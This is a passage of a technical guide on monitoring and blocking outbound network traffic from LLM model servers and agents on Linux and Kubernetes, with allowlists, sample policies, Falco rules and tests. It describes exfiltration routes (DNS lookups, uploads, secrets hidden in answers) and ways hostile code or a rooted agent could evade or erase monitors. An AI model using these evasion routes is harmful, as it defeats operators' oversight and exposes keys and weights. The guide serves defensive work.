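Linux's io_uring interface can cause a similar gap. It lets a program put network operations in a queue that it shares with the kernel, so the program can open a connection without making a connect call. Digregorio and colleagues note that eBPF programs can also attach to functions inside the kernel and to its security hooks. A probe there should detect the connection attempt however the program made it.

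### A list for one server

In this invented example, vLLM runs one model across two machines and accepts only text. A separate program downloads the weights before vLLM opens them. The list below shows the first machine's connections. "In" means the other end opens the connection.

| Process | Phase | Other end | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download program | Loading | Resolver, 10.0.1.2, port 53 | Out | Finds the model store's address |
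| Download program | Loading | Model store, port 443 | Out | Fetches the weights |
| API server | Inference | Gateway, 10.0.1.5 | In, to port 8000 | Carries requests and answers |
| API server | Any | Metrics collector, 10.0.1.9 | In, to port 8000 | Reads the server's counters |
| API server, engine core, workers | Any | 127.0.0.1, on ports recorded at start-up | Both | Connects the server's own processes |
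| Engine core, workers | Any | Second machine, 10.0.5.12, ports 29500 and 14579 | Both | Coordinates the machines and moves the KV cache |

Programs on the same machine can reach each other through the loopback address, 127.0.0.1. vLLM's *Security* gives the two ports in the last row as defaults and 127.0.0.1 as the default address for both, so an operator with two machines has to change the address. The software may open further connections between the machines on ports it picks at start-up. The operator can record these ports over several restarts or, if the software allows it, restrict them to a fixed range.

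The gateway and the metrics collector both open connections to the API server, which replies over them. The server therefore has no reason to open a connection to either, and the monitor should flag any that it opens. Expected addresses and ports differ between set-ups. In NVIDIA's *vLLM Observability*, for example, Dynamo publishes its metrics on port 8081, while LMCache, a separate caching program, uses port 8080.

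The resolver appears only in the loading phase. All later entries are numeric addresses, so no process needs to look up a name once the weights are on the disk. Any lookup during inference is therefore unexpected, even for a familiar name. The model store is also limited to the loading phase, for the reason given in the earlier Monday and Tuesday example.

The entry for the second machine permits traffic from PyTorch features that, according to the vLLM project, don't encrypt messages or check who is connecting. The project recommends an isolated network for them. PyTorch may also listen on every network interface, even if the model runs on a single machine. The operator should therefore flag any inbound connection to the ports these features use if it comes from a machine other than the listed one.

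### Removing usage reports and hub lookups

A default installation would need more entries, for vLLM's usage reports and for lookups on Hugging Face's hub. Turning these off is better than listing them.

The operator can stop the usage reports by setting any one of the variables VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS, VLLM_DO_NOT_TRACK or DO_NOT_TRACK to 1, or by creating a file named do_not_track in the .config/vllm folder of the home directory. vLLM checks these once and keeps the result, so the operator has to make the change before the server starts. The VLLM_USAGE_STATS_SERVER setting determines where the reports go. An operator could use it to send them to an internal collector, but anyone who can change the process's settings could send them elsewhere. A monitor should therefore never exempt telemetry without checking the destination address.

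Hugging Face's libraries have separate settings for telemetry and for hub access. According to the *Hub Python Library documentation*, the usage data reported varies by library, but all the libraries share the code for sending it, so HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1 turns telemetry off for all of them. A library can still contact the hub to check whether a file has changed. The operator can prevent this by setting HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1, which makes the Transformers library run from files already on the disk. The model won't load unless the operator has already downloaded all the files it needs.

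Settings don't always have the expected effect. In the forum thread *CAS service error when downloading gated models on Databricks*, a user reports that a library kept contacting a storage host after the user had turned off the feature that used that host. This is a single report, and the cause may have been specific to that user's system. It's easy to check whether a setting worked by watching the server's lookups and connection attempts for an hour, which is long enough to cover six of the reports vLLM sends every ten minutes.

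Blocking rules also need testing. The InsiderLLM guide reports trying several ways to cut off a local agent from the network. One of them, based on per-user service files in Linux, appeared to work but let all traffic through. The simplest test is to try connecting to an unlisted address from the serving process's own account, then confirm that the connection fails and that the monitor records the attempt.

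Once the reports have stopped, their destinations should stay off the list of expected addresses. Then, if an upgrade drops one of the variables, the monitor will flag the first report that goes out.

### Shortcuts that permit too much

Exempting whole groups of addresses takes less work than maintaining a list by process, phase and port, but each of the usual exemptions leaves a gap that an attacker can use.

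Loopback traffic can be unsafe even though it never leaves the machine, because it can reach any local service, including ones that accept commands without a password because their developers expected only local users. *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through `MediaConnector` class*, an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.5.0 until the fix in 0.11.0. Like the LMDeploy flaw, it let a user enter an internal address where the server expected an image. In one example from the entry, the user enters the loopback address with port 8080, and vLLM sends a request there.

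vLLM's own port is another local target. Its optional API key protects only the addresses that begin with /v1. A program on the same machine can pause all text generation without the key. A loopback entry should therefore name the processes and ports at both ends.

Organisations use private address ranges, such as those beginning with 10 or 192.168, for internal machines, including databases, management services and other model servers. Many of these have weak protection because outsiders can't reach them directly. According to OSV, an attacker could exploit the vLLM flaw to try internal addresses, then use the response times and error messages to learn which ones exist. In a deployment coordinated by llm-d, the attacker could also make the server report a false figure for KV cache use, which might cause a wrong scaling decision or a shutdown.

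Exempting private addresses can hide attacks. Ali and Case ran the TensorAbuse attacks with a stand-in for the attacker's server at 192.168.29.129, a private address, so a monitor that ignored private ranges would have missed every outbound connection. They used this address only for convenience in the lab, but an intruder who controls an internal machine could use that machine as a relay and avoid detection in the same way.

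The cloud metadata service usually has the address 169.254.169.254, which is neither public nor in the ordinary private ranges. A rule that flags only public destinations would miss a process collecting the machine's cloud credentials from this service. The download program may need those credentials to reach the model store, but the API server and workers in the example don't. Tools are a particular risk. The vLLM project offers an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written Python in a container, and warns that the container has no network isolation by default and may be able to reach the metadata service and the local network.

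Shared hosting makes exemptions for outside services risky. *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations*, from the data-management company Cloudera, includes every name that ends in cloudfront.net. CloudFront is Amazon's content delivery network, whose servers hold copies of many customers' files. Any customer, including an attacker, can get such a name. The list also contains an NVIDIA telemetry host, so an operator who copied the whole list would approve reports that the server may not need to send.

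An allowed resolver can carry data out even if the server can reach nothing else. Hostile code splits a secret into pieces and looks up names that contain them, all under a domain the attacker owns. The resolver has no stored answers for these names, so it forwards the lookups to the attacker's name server, which records them. A name can have at most 253 characters, enough for about 140 bytes of encoded data after leaving room for the attacker's domain. A 3,000-byte private key would need about 22 lookups. Forty gigabytes of weights would need nearly 290 million, or about a month at 100 lookups a second, so the method suits passwords and keys much better than models. Allowing the resolver only during loading closes this route for most of the time the server runs. During loading, the resolver can refuse every name except the store's.

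If an allowed model store is a public hub or a shared cloud service, the attacker may have an account on it, and hostile code can use the attacker's password to upload data there. Some Qwen3.8 models contacted invented addresses that belonged to Alibaba Cloud's storage service, so an allowlist that covered the whole service would have permitted them.

A program that is only allowed to download can still send a little data in the request itself. InsiderLLM describes a bug report in which an agent's tool fetched 11 made-up storage addresses, one of which included a fragment of the file the agent was working on. The project's author found no secrets in the addresses, but a key could have left the machine the same way.

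The operator can limit the damage by comparing the bytes sent with the bytes received. For example, a program that downloads 40 gigabytes in 5,000 pieces, with a two-kilobyte request for each, sends ten megabytes in total. A limit of 20 megabytes on sent data would stop an upload of the weights almost immediately, but it would not stop the program from sending a key, which is much smaller.

### Lists by IP address and lists by name

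The kernel handles connections by IP address, so the monitor can immediately compare each connection attempt with a list of expected IP addresses. Changing a name's DNS records doesn't affect this check. The list works well for the internal machines in the example, because the operator controls their addresses.

A list of expected addresses works badly for outside services. A content delivery network may return different addresses for the same name from one hour to the next, and each address may serve thousands of unrelated sites. The list will then cause false alarms when the addresses change, and it will let through traffic to any other site that shares a listed address.

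A list of host names remains valid when their addresses change, but the names change too. In the forum thread *Download via Xet* (2026), a user listed the hosts needed for downloads from Hugging Face. A respondent compared this list with the company's official table as of 22 July 2026, which contained nine names. The user's list lacked the newer delivery hosts and the European ones for Xet, the hub's storage system, and included two names that weren't in the table. Cloudera's list includes one of those two names and lacks four of the table's nine. The respondent recommended the official table but warned against assuming it is permanent.

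The kernel identifies the destination of a connection only by IP address, not by domain name. A host monitor can record the address returned by each DNS lookup and assign the name to any later connection to that address. This fails if an allowed site and a hostile site share an address, because a program can look up the allowed name, connect to the shared address and then request the hostile site inside the encrypted connection.

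A proxy gives the operator more control. The program sends the proxy a name, and the proxy checks it against the list, looks up the address and makes the connection. The server then needs no resolver and no direct route to the outside, and its own list needs only one entry for all outside services. But unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, it still can't identify which site the program requests when several share an address.

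vLLM has a name list of its own, for servers that fetch images, audio or video. An operator can use the option `--allowed-media-domains` to restrict these fetches to certain sites. vLLM also suggests turning off redirects, because a listed site could otherwise send the server on to an unlisted one.

The host name check can fail. In the code that OSV quotes in a second entry, vLLM uses one function to extract the host name for the check, then passes the original URL to different code that makes the connection. If the two parse an unusual URL differently, vLLM could approve one host and contact another. The owner of a listed name can also point it at an internal address. It is therefore safer to check both the name and the IP address it resolves to, and to refuse loopback, private and metadata addresses whatever the name.

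For most servers, it is probably best to list internal machines by address, process and port, and outside services by name through a proxy. Container platforms can enforce parts of this list, but the operator has to write it first.

### Combining the list with open requests

The list and the count of open requests give four cases. An address is expected only if the list contains it for that process in that phase. The table applies once the server is ready for requests, because loading has its own entries in the list.

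| | Address expected | Address not expected |
|---|---|---|
| Request open | Record the connection. Flag it only if the amount of data is unusual. | Flag it and save the details of all open requests. Check whether one of them asked for this address. |
| No request open | Record it if the address is on the background list. Otherwise flag it at low priority and look for a delayed job. | Flag it immediately at the highest priority. Block it if the operator's rules allow. |

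Most traffic on a healthy server falls in the top left cell. Data that leaves through an allowed machine also falls there, so the amount of traffic matters even in this cell.

The top right cell is the hardest to deal with because it includes both attacks, such as the forged LMDeploy fetches, and ordinary use, such as a search tool's first visit to a new site. According to OSV, software coordinating many servers can't easily distinguish vLLM's own connections from those that a user caused. One solution is to have a separate process or proxy make every fetch that a user or tool requests. The API server and the workers then have no reason to contact a new address, so the operator can treat any such contact much more seriously.

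The case in the bottom left cell probably has an innocent explanation. The two machines in the example might exchange data while they rebalance the model. But the operator can't rule out from the list that a compromised worker is copying weights to its neighbour, so they should compare the volume with earlier transfers of the same kind.

After the monitor allows for the grace period and clock errors, the case in the bottom right cell has few innocent explanations. The most likely is telemetry that an update has turned back on.

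An attacker can hold a request open, so an unexpected address should raise a flag in both cells. The request count should affect only the flag's priority and where the operator looks first.

### Linking a file read to a later send

An address list doesn't show what a connection carries. ModelShield can sometimes detect that a process has sent out a particular file, even if it can't read the encrypted data.

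When a process opens a file or a network connection, the kernel gives it a small number called a descriptor. Later calls use this number instead of the file's path or the remote address. ModelShield keeps a table of descriptors and paths for each process, so it knows which file a read refers to. The following steps show how it could detect the TensorAbuse file leak, with invented numbers:

1. The process opens the private key for reading and gets descriptor 7. ModelShield stores the number with the path.
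2. The process reads 2,600 bytes from descriptor 7. ModelShield finds the path in its table, recognises a sensitive file and stores the byte count.
3. The process connects descriptor 9 to an outside address.
4. The process sends 2,750 bytes on descriptor 9. This is the descriptor from step 3, and the size is plausible for the key plus some formatting, so ModelShield reports a theft.

If the process had sent the 2,750 bytes on descriptor 12, which belonged to some other connection, the pattern would not have been complete.

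The descriptors reliably link the read to the file and the send to the remote address. Only the order of events and the byte count link the read to the send, and the byte count is weak evidence. ModelShield has to allow for hexadecimal encoding, which doubles the size of the data, so a 2,600-byte file could match any send between 2,600 and about 5,200 bytes. An ordinary 700-token answer is about 2,800 characters, so it would also match if the server sent it in one piece.

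In Ali and Case's test of the IP exposure attack, which needs only a connection, ModelShield correctly flagged the connection but also reported a theft of hardware information, because the process had read the file describing the machine's processor before it sent data. The link between the two events may be coincidental. TensorFlow may well have read the file for its own purposes, since frameworks often check what hardware is available. The model was malicious either way, but on a live server the same combination could lead ModelShield to report a harmless connection as theft.

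An attacker who knows the method can avoid it by compressing the file, which changes its size, or by sending it in pieces of 100 bytes. Ali and Case describe comparing a read with one later send, so pieces that small would probably fall below the range. A monitor could instead add up all the bytes sent on a connection, but this would produce more coincidental matches. A program can also map a file into memory and use its contents without a read call, which leaves no byte count to compare.

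On a live server, the method is therefore most useful for deciding which flags to investigate first. A match between a private key and an unlisted address is strong evidence of theft, because the serving process has no reason to access the key, while a match between a configuration file and an answer to a client is very weak evidence.

### Data that leaves in an answer

No check on connections can detect a secret that hostile code hides in an ordinary answer to a request from the attacker.

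Each answer can carry only a small amount of data, but that is enough for a key. A 3,000-byte key encoded in Base64 is about as long as a 1,000-token answer. Copying 40 gigabytes of weights this way would take more than 13 million answers of that length, and that volume would be obvious in the gateway's totals for the client's account.

The gateway can also compare the length of each answer with the number of tokens the model generated. If hostile code adds such a key to a 50-token answer, the answer will be about 20 times longer than it should be. But the token count comes from the server, so the same code could report a higher count. It could also replace the model's text with the secret and keep the length the same.

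The operator has to inspect the text to find the secret itself. A program at the gateway can search each answer for the organisation's own passwords and keys, which works if the attacker sends them unchanged. The program can also search for simple encodings of them, such as Base64, but it would miss secrets encrypted with a key that only the attacker knows.

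## Monitoring a model in a container

A container platform can enforce much of a list of expected addresses and gives the monitor tidier records than an ordinary host does. It also rewrites some addresses in transit, so two monitors can record different addresses for the same connection.

### What a container adds to the records

Kubernetes runs containers in pods. A pod is one or more containers that run on the same machine, called a node, and share one network address. Each pod normally has its own network interfaces, so only that pod's traffic crosses them.

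The kernel also tracks CPU time and memory use separately for each container. If hostile code starts a mining program inside the server's container, the program's CPU time counts towards that container's total, whatever the program is called.

A container also has a more stable identity than a process. Process numbers change at every restart, but an image keeps its digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, and pods keep the labels the operator gives them. The operator can therefore write one list of expected addresses for all pods labelled as model servers. A digest doesn't establish that an image is clean, since the malicious model in the KServe demonstration was hidden inside an image. The digest also doesn't cover weights that the server loads from a separate volume, so the monitor should record a fingerprint of the model artefact too.

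These accounts don't include GPU time. If two containers share a GPU, the device-wide meters add up their work, and one container's requests look like unexplained computing in the other's idle window. The operator then has to count the open requests of both. If each container's server gets 0.1 requests a second, then by the earlier formula, the shared GPU is in an idle window 30% of the time, compared with 55% for a GPU with one server. Giving each server its own GPU avoids this.

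### Addresses that change on the way

A pod usually gets a new address whenever Kubernetes recreates it. The address 10.244.3.17 might belong to a model server at nine o'clock and to an unrelated program twenty minutes later. The monitor therefore needs a record of which pod held each address and when, or it will attribute some old events to the wrong pod.

Programs often reach a group of pods through a Service, a fixed virtual address that Kubernetes assigns to the group. Suppose a program connects to the Service address 10.96.0.20 and the node redirects the connection to a pod at 10.244.3.17. A system-call monitor records the Service address, while a monitor after the redirection records the pod's address.

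When a pod's traffic leaves the cluster, the node usually replaces the pod's address with its own. A firewall then records only that one of perhaps thirty pods on the node contacted an outside server. The node's translation table links the original and rewritten addresses, but the node deletes each entry soon after the connection ends, so the operator has to log the entries as they appear.

Address rewriting also affects blocking. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* does not define whether a rule applies before or after the rewriting, so a rule about a range of outside addresses may miss a connection that is first addressed to a Service.

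A proxy hides the final destination from the host monitor, which records only a connection to the proxy. The operator can recover the destination by matching the connection's source port and time with the proxy's log, if the log includes the port.

Kubernetes health probes go straight from the node to the pod, so they look like requests that bypassed the gateway. Network policies can't block them, because Kubernetes always allows traffic to a pod from its own node. The monitor should recognise probes by both their source and the path they request. It should flag any other traffic from the node, since an intruder there could use the same route.

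### Four places for a monitor

| Position | What it records | What it misses | Can the model's process tamper with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the container | Framework calls, phases and request identifiers | Other containers, and whatever hostile code hides from it | Yes, if both use the same account or the process has root access |
| Companion container in the same pod | Requests that pass through it, including host names | Traffic that goes around it and, by default, the process responsible | Not easily, but the process may be able to bypass it |
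| Host, through eBPF | System calls from every container on the node, with the process and its parent | The contents of encrypted traffic, GPU arithmetic and RDMA transfers | Only with control of the host or access to the monitor's controls |
| Network edge | Traffic that leaves the node or cluster | The process, loopback traffic, traffic within a node and often the pod | No, but it can disguise its traffic |

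A monitor inside the container can help label activity, but it offers weak protection. ccvm, a small project that runs coding agents in a guest system, installs its firewall inside that guest, and the project warns that an agent with root access could erase the rules. ccvm therefore removes the agent's root access whenever the operator sets a list of allowed addresses. An audit found that a setting in the Nix package manager still gave the agent equivalent access, which the project has since fixed. Many container images run their main program as root by default, so a model server can easily have the same problem.

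A companion container can do more if it is a proxy. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* (2026) describes an open-source proxy for agents. The agent's process holds passwords and keys but can reach the network only through the proxy, which holds no secrets. Pipelock searches requests for 48 kinds of credential, including encoded ones, and can limit how much data the agent sends to each domain. It blocks anything it can't scan. But Pipelock relies on another control, such as a firewall or a Kubernetes policy, to block the agent's direct access to the network.

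On Kubernetes, a network policy can't give internet access to a proxy but not to the server in the same pod, because Kubernetes applies each policy equally to all of a pod's containers. The simplest solution is to run the proxy in its own pod.

Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* argues for monitoring from the host, where an eBPF monitor is out of the agent's reach and covers pods that are already running without any change to them. Tigera sells security software for Kubernetes, but the argument is sound if the operator also protects the monitor's controls. Objective Development's *Little Snitch for Linux* warns that, by default, any local program can open the control page of its eBPF-based filter, so a malicious program could switch the filter off. A container normally can't reach a page on the host's loopback address, but it can if it uses the host's network.

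Monitoring at the network edge gives the least detail but is the hardest to corrupt. A firewall there first reported ROME's traffic. For most operators, the best arrangement is probably a host monitor and an edge log, with code inside the server supplying only the phase and request labels.

### A worked deployment on Kubernetes

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of agent assessments by the company's red team, which tests systems by attacking them. Missing controls on outbound network traffic were one of four failings the team typically found in agents it could exploit. NVIDIA recommends blocking outbound traffic by default and enforcing this outside the model's control.

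In this invented example, an agent answers questions and can search the web. A tool runner receives users' requests from the gateway, sends prompts to the model server, reads the model's text and runs the searches. The model server runs on one machine. All the pods below are in a Kubernetes namespace (a named group of resources) called `models`.

| Pod | Outbound connections it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
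| Model server | None | It only replies to connections that others open |
| Download job | Proxy, port 3128 | Fetches the weights and exits |
| Tool runner | Model server, port 8000, and proxy, port 3128 | Sends prompts and carries out searches |
| Proxy | Resolver, and public addresses on port 443 | Checks each name against a list and connects |

The operator starts by denying all egress. This is Kubernetes' own example, with the namespace added:

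```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-egress
  namespace: models
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
```

The empty `podSelector` selects every pod in the namespace. A second policy then admits the tool runner's two destinations:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: tool-runner-egress
  namespace: models
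spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: tool-runner
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: model-server
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: egress-proxy
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 3128
```

The download job and the proxy need similar policies. The proxy's policy should exclude the cloud metadata address and all private addresses except the resolver's. The model server needs no egress policy beyond the first, because Kubernetes lets a pod reply on any connection it was allowed to receive. An ingress policy should admit only the tool runner and the metrics collector to port 8000.

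The first policy also blocks name lookups. Kubernetes' documentation suggests a separate rule for pods that need them, but the tool runner doesn't need them if the operator gives it the fixed Service addresses of the proxy and the model server. Keeping lookups blocked closes the route through the resolver described in the previous section.

The tools need their own pod because a pod's network policy covers all of its containers. If the tool runner shared a pod with the model server, the server could also reach the proxy. For the same reason, a separate job downloads the weights and writes them to a volume that the server can read but not change. If an init container, which runs before the main container starts, downloaded the weights in the server's pod, the server would keep the permission to download for as long as it ran.

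Policies are additive, so one can't block traffic that another allows. If somebody adds a policy for debugging that allows all egress and forgets to remove it, the default denial no longer has any effect. In an ingress rule, a namespace selector and a pod selector in the same entry must both match. An extra dash turns them into two entries, either of which is enough, and may let in every pod in the other namespace.

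Some traffic isn't subject to these policies. A pod can always connect to itself and to its own node. Most network plugins also ignore the policies for pods that use the host's network, which some operators choose for speed when a model spans several machines. The policies cover only TCP, UDP and SCTP, so the operator can't assume that they block other protocols or RDMA.

### Enforcement and records with Cilium

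Kubernetes relies on a network plugin to enforce network policies. If the plugin doesn't support them, Kubernetes still accepts the policy files, but they have no effect. According to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*, clusters on its platform up to Kubernetes 1.29 used a plugin called Flannel by default, which doesn't support network policies there. Clusters from version 1.30 use Cilium, which does.

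Cilium is built on eBPF and groups pods by their labels, so its decisions don't depend on addresses that may change. Its own policy type can also allow outside destinations by name. Cilium learns a name's addresses from DNS responses, so it has the shared-address problem described in the previous section.

Kubernetes can't log the connections that a policy allows or blocks. hoop.dev, a company that sells access-control software, notes that the Cilium plugin can export flow logs and the Calico plugin can log policy decisions. The operator should turn on one of these, because otherwise the policy may stop an attack without anyone finding out.

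### One host rule for unexpected connections

The flow log doesn't record which process made a connection, so the example also needs a monitor on the host. Falco, an open-source program, compares system calls with a set of rules. Its *Default Rules* includes a rule for outbound connections to any destination outside a list of allowed addresses, networks and names, but the project has deprecated the rule and switched it off, warning that it needs careful preparation and can produce a lot of noise.

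As of July 2025, Falco's standard package included only 25 of its 90 rules. One of these detects a program whose input or output is redirected to a network connection, as in many reverse shells. The rules that detect contact with a cloud metadata service are in a separate package that the operator has to install.

The noise should be much less of a problem here, because the model server has no reason to open any connection except to itself. An illustrative rule would be:

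```yaml
- list: model_server_images
  items: [registry.example/vllm]

- rule: Unexpected connection from model server
  desc: The model server contacted something other than itself
  condition: >
    (evt.type=connect or
     (evt.type in (sendto, sendmsg) and fd.l4proto=udp))
    and fd.sockfamily=ip
    and container.image.repository in (model_server_images)
    and not fd.snet in ("127.0.0.0/8")
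  output: >
    Unexpected connection (connection=%fd.name process=%proc.name
    parent=%proc.pname command=%proc.cmdline %container.info)
  priority: WARNING
```

The first condition covers connection attempts and UDP messages sent without a connection. The rest limit the rule to IP addresses, the server's image and destinations outside the machine's loopback range. The rule would catch a connection to the node, which the network policy can't block. The rule lists the system calls explicitly because Falco's shorthand for outbound traffic may leave out private addresses, depending on the version. An operator should test how the installed version handles failed attempts.

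Ready-made container rules often make exceptions that suit other software. Elastic's *Egress Connection from Entrypoint in Container* (2024) detects outbound connections made within three seconds of the container's start script. It ignores private addresses and the address range that contains the metadata service. To reduce noise, it also ignores connections to port 443 from any process whose name starts with "python". The rule could therefore miss the false LoRA weights described earlier, because vLLM is a Python program and the weights sent their data over HTTPS, which normally uses that port. Most large models also take longer than three seconds to load, so any connection made after loading would usually fall outside the rule's time window.

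### Blocking a connection inside the kernel

Falco reports a connection in this example but doesn't stop it. Vigil, from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, is designed to do both. Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* and Vector Institute's *vigil*, which describes the architecture, explain how it works:

1. A program on the host finds AI processes by their name or command line and attaches eBPF probes.
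2. When a process starts under the name given in a profile, Vigil adds its number to a table. The process's children join the table automatically, and Vigil removes each number when the process ends. An agent's copy of git therefore counts as part of the agent, while an unrelated copy doesn't.
3. When a watched process tries to connect, a security hook in the kernel looks for the destination in a table of blocked addresses. If it finds a match, the system call fails before the connection opens.
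4. Vigil also passes the event to a program outside the kernel, which compares it with the profile, writes an entry in the audit log and can add new addresses to the blocked table.

If Vigil adds an address to the table only after it appears in an event, the first connection to that address could get through. The operator should test Vigil with an address that nothing on the machine has contacted before. An IPv6 address is also worth testing, because the hook's table is called `blocked_ipv4` and may hold only IPv4 addresses.

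A process can change its name, so finding it by name is unreliable against hostile code. NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox instead gets the path of the running program from the kernel. This path is harder to fake but does little to identify vLLM, because it points to the Python interpreter, which other Python programs may also use. The container's image is a better identifier for a model server.

Vigil requires Linux 5.7 or later and a boot setting that turns on the security hooks. Its architecture page lists a profile for vLLM, but its main page marks the vLLM and llama.cpp profiles as "coming soon", so an operator may have to write one. The sample profile on the main page allows connections to every IPv4 address and would have to be much stricter to be useful here.

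### A trial run before deployment

An operator can also examine a model artefact before loading it on the production server. Dyana, an open-source tool from the security company Dreadnode, loads and runs a file in a Docker container while Tracee, an eBPF-based tracer, records its behaviour. Dyana then reports on GPU memory, file access, network requests and security-related events. By default, the container has no network access and can't write to the folder that holds the file.

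According to the OffSecML wiki, a collection of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them, Dyana is less likely than a file scanner to flag harmless uses of pickle. Dyana records what the code does during a trial run, so a risky format alone doesn't count against the model.

Running the container without a network protects the operator but limits the test. If a file tries to download a second program, the trace will show the failed connection but not what that program would have done. The operator can allow network access with the `--allow-network` option, ideally to a stand-in server instead of the internet. Docker containers also share the host's kernel. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends using a virtual machine to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's, which is a sensible precaution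 for a file that may be malicious.

If the artefact comes from a trusted source, the files and addresses in the trace are also a good first draft of the list of actions expected during loading. The trace can still miss a payload that is delayed until after the trial ends.

### A profile learned on the live system

Prisma Cloud, a commercial security product from Palo Alto Networks, builds the list of expected actions automatically. According to its *Runtime defense for containers*, the product observes each new image for one hour and treats the processes and network activity it finds as permitted. A 24-hour dry run follows. If the container's behaviour changes during that time, Prisma Cloud goes back to learning for another 24 hours. After that, it reports departures from the list.

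The dry run makes up for a short learning period. A server that gets 0.1 requests a second handles about 360 in the first hour. A legitimate event that happens once in 1,000 requests has about a 70% chance of not occurring in that hour, but it will almost certainly occur in the next 24 hours.

The same process can make an attack look normal. Suppose the artefact contains a program that contacts an outside server every 15 minutes. It would do so four times in the learning hour, and Prisma Cloud may add both the program and its traffic to the profile. During learning, Prisma Cloud reports only known threats, such as malicious files it recognises or connections to high-risk addresses, and a newly rented server probably wouldn't be one of these. A payload that first runs during the dry run may also go undetected, because a change in behaviour sends the profile back to learning.

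According to Prisma Cloud's documentation, if a container runs ping during the learning period, a later check for programs that gain extra privileges will not flag ping, however the check is set. Extending the learning period doesn't change this, because the product keeps everything it has already learned. Even after learning ends, Prisma Cloud can raise a single alert for activity it rates as low severity and then add that activity to the profile.

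The operator can reduce this risk by building the profile on an isolated server with a trusted artefact, then comparing it with a manually written list. In the worked example, the correct list of outbound connections for the model server is empty, so any learned entry needs an explanation. An explicit denial overrides a learned permission, so the operator can use one to block a single bad entry. If the whole profile is suspect, starting again with a new image is safer, because Prisma Cloud creates a separate profile for each image digest.

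If a server loads its weights from a volume, the image digest doesn't change when the model does, so a new model doesn't start a new learning period. This helps if the old profile is clean, because a hostile replacement can't add its own behaviour to it. If the operator packs the weights into the image, every model update changes the digest and starts another hour of learning.

Prisma Cloud monitors DNS lookups and learns from them only while the operator has this setting turned on. For connections by IP address, it can raise an alert or stop the whole container, but it can't refuse a single connection, so a short transfer may finish before the container stops.

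### Blocks that failed silently

InsiderLLM tested network blocks on Ubuntu 24.04 with a stand-in agent for its November 2026 guide, and two of the blocks failed without an obvious error.

One set-up from the previous section, which used systemd user units, let all traffic through, probably because a user's own service manager lacks the privileges to cut off the network. An operator who reviewed only the configuration would have found nothing wrong.

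The other was a firewall rule that accepted traffic from every user except the agent. It blocked too much, because it also refused the last packets of every other user's connections. This is plausibly because the kernel can send those packets after a program has closed the connection, when they no longer have an owner for the rule to check. A rule that rejected the agent's packets and accepted the rest would be safer. It would let ownerless packets through, but the agent would have no open connection for them to belong to.

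A proxy can also miss traffic without any sign that it has. INNOQ (2026), a software consultancy, points out that programs in a development sandbox can ignore the proxy setting and connect directly, so it adds a firewall that drops outbound traffic that bypasses the proxy. Its example makes an exception for port 53, to any address, so that name lookups work. Hostile code could use that port to reach any server that listens on it, but INNOQ notes that the operator can restrict the rule to particular resolvers.

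Some systems run an agent even when its sandbox can't start. GitLab, a software development platform, runs its agents in a sandbox only if the image contains the sandbox program and the job has certain privileges. Otherwise, the agent runs without one, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead. This setting still depends on finding the sandbox program in the image, so GitLab can't guarantee isolation for customers who supply their own images.

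### How to verify a block

The operator needs a test server on the internet that records everything it receives. Before applying the policy, the operator connects to the test server from the model server's container and confirms that the connection arrives. Without this step, a later failure to connect might only mean that the test server was down.

After applying the policy, the operator repeats the attempt in several forms:

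| Attempt from the model server's container | Correct result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the test server by numeric address | Fails | The plugin isn't enforcing the policy |
| Connect to it over IPv6 | Fails | The rules cover only IPv4 |
| Send it a UDP packet | Nothing arrives | The rules cover only TCP |
| Look up a made-up name in a domain the operator owns | The domain's name server receives nothing | The resolver can carry data out |
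| Connect to the cloud metadata address | Fails | The server may be able to get cloud credentials |
| Connect to the tool runner | Fails | Another policy allows traffic within the namespace |
| Connect to an open port on the node | May succeed, but Falco reports it | The host rule isn't working |

The operator can tell whether a UDP packet got through only from the test server's log, because the sender isn't told whether it arrived. The operator should also check that the model still answers an ordinary question and that the blocked attempts appear in Cilium's flow log.

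The tests should run under the same account and in the same container as the server. Many images lack the necessary tools, in which case Kubernetes can attach a temporary debugging container to the pod. This container shares the pod's network, so tests run from it are also subject to the network policy. But it has a different image, so the Falco rule above would not apply to it, and it may run under a different account from the one that a per-user firewall rule covers.

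A block can also start late if the operator creates the policy and the pod at about the same time. The pod may then run unprotected until the plugin has processed the policy, and Kubernetes offers no way to check when that happens. One solution is an init container that tries to reach the test server and lets the model server start only after an attempt has failed, so the model server won't start if the plugin never applies the policy.

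Depending on the plugin, a policy change may not affect connections that are already open, so after tightening a policy, the operator should restart the affected pods and test again. Repeating the tests on every node after an upgrade is also worthwhile, because each node enforces the rules for its own pods.

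## How well behavioural monitors have performed in tests

An operator can check that a block works in an afternoon, but measuring how often a monitor misses attacks or raises false alarms takes much longer because it requires many files whose behaviour is already known. The main published figures come from four studies in which model files were scanned on isolated machines, so the results apply only partly to a live server.

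### One tool with two false-alarm rates

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) ran the earliest of these tests in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. Their tool, which later papers call ModelTracer, loaded 12,973 models from Hugging Face and recorded the Python functions and system calls each one used. It flagged any model whose trace contained one of a few suspicious operations, such as opening a socket, starting a program or changing a file's permissions. The researchers then checked the flagged files by hand.

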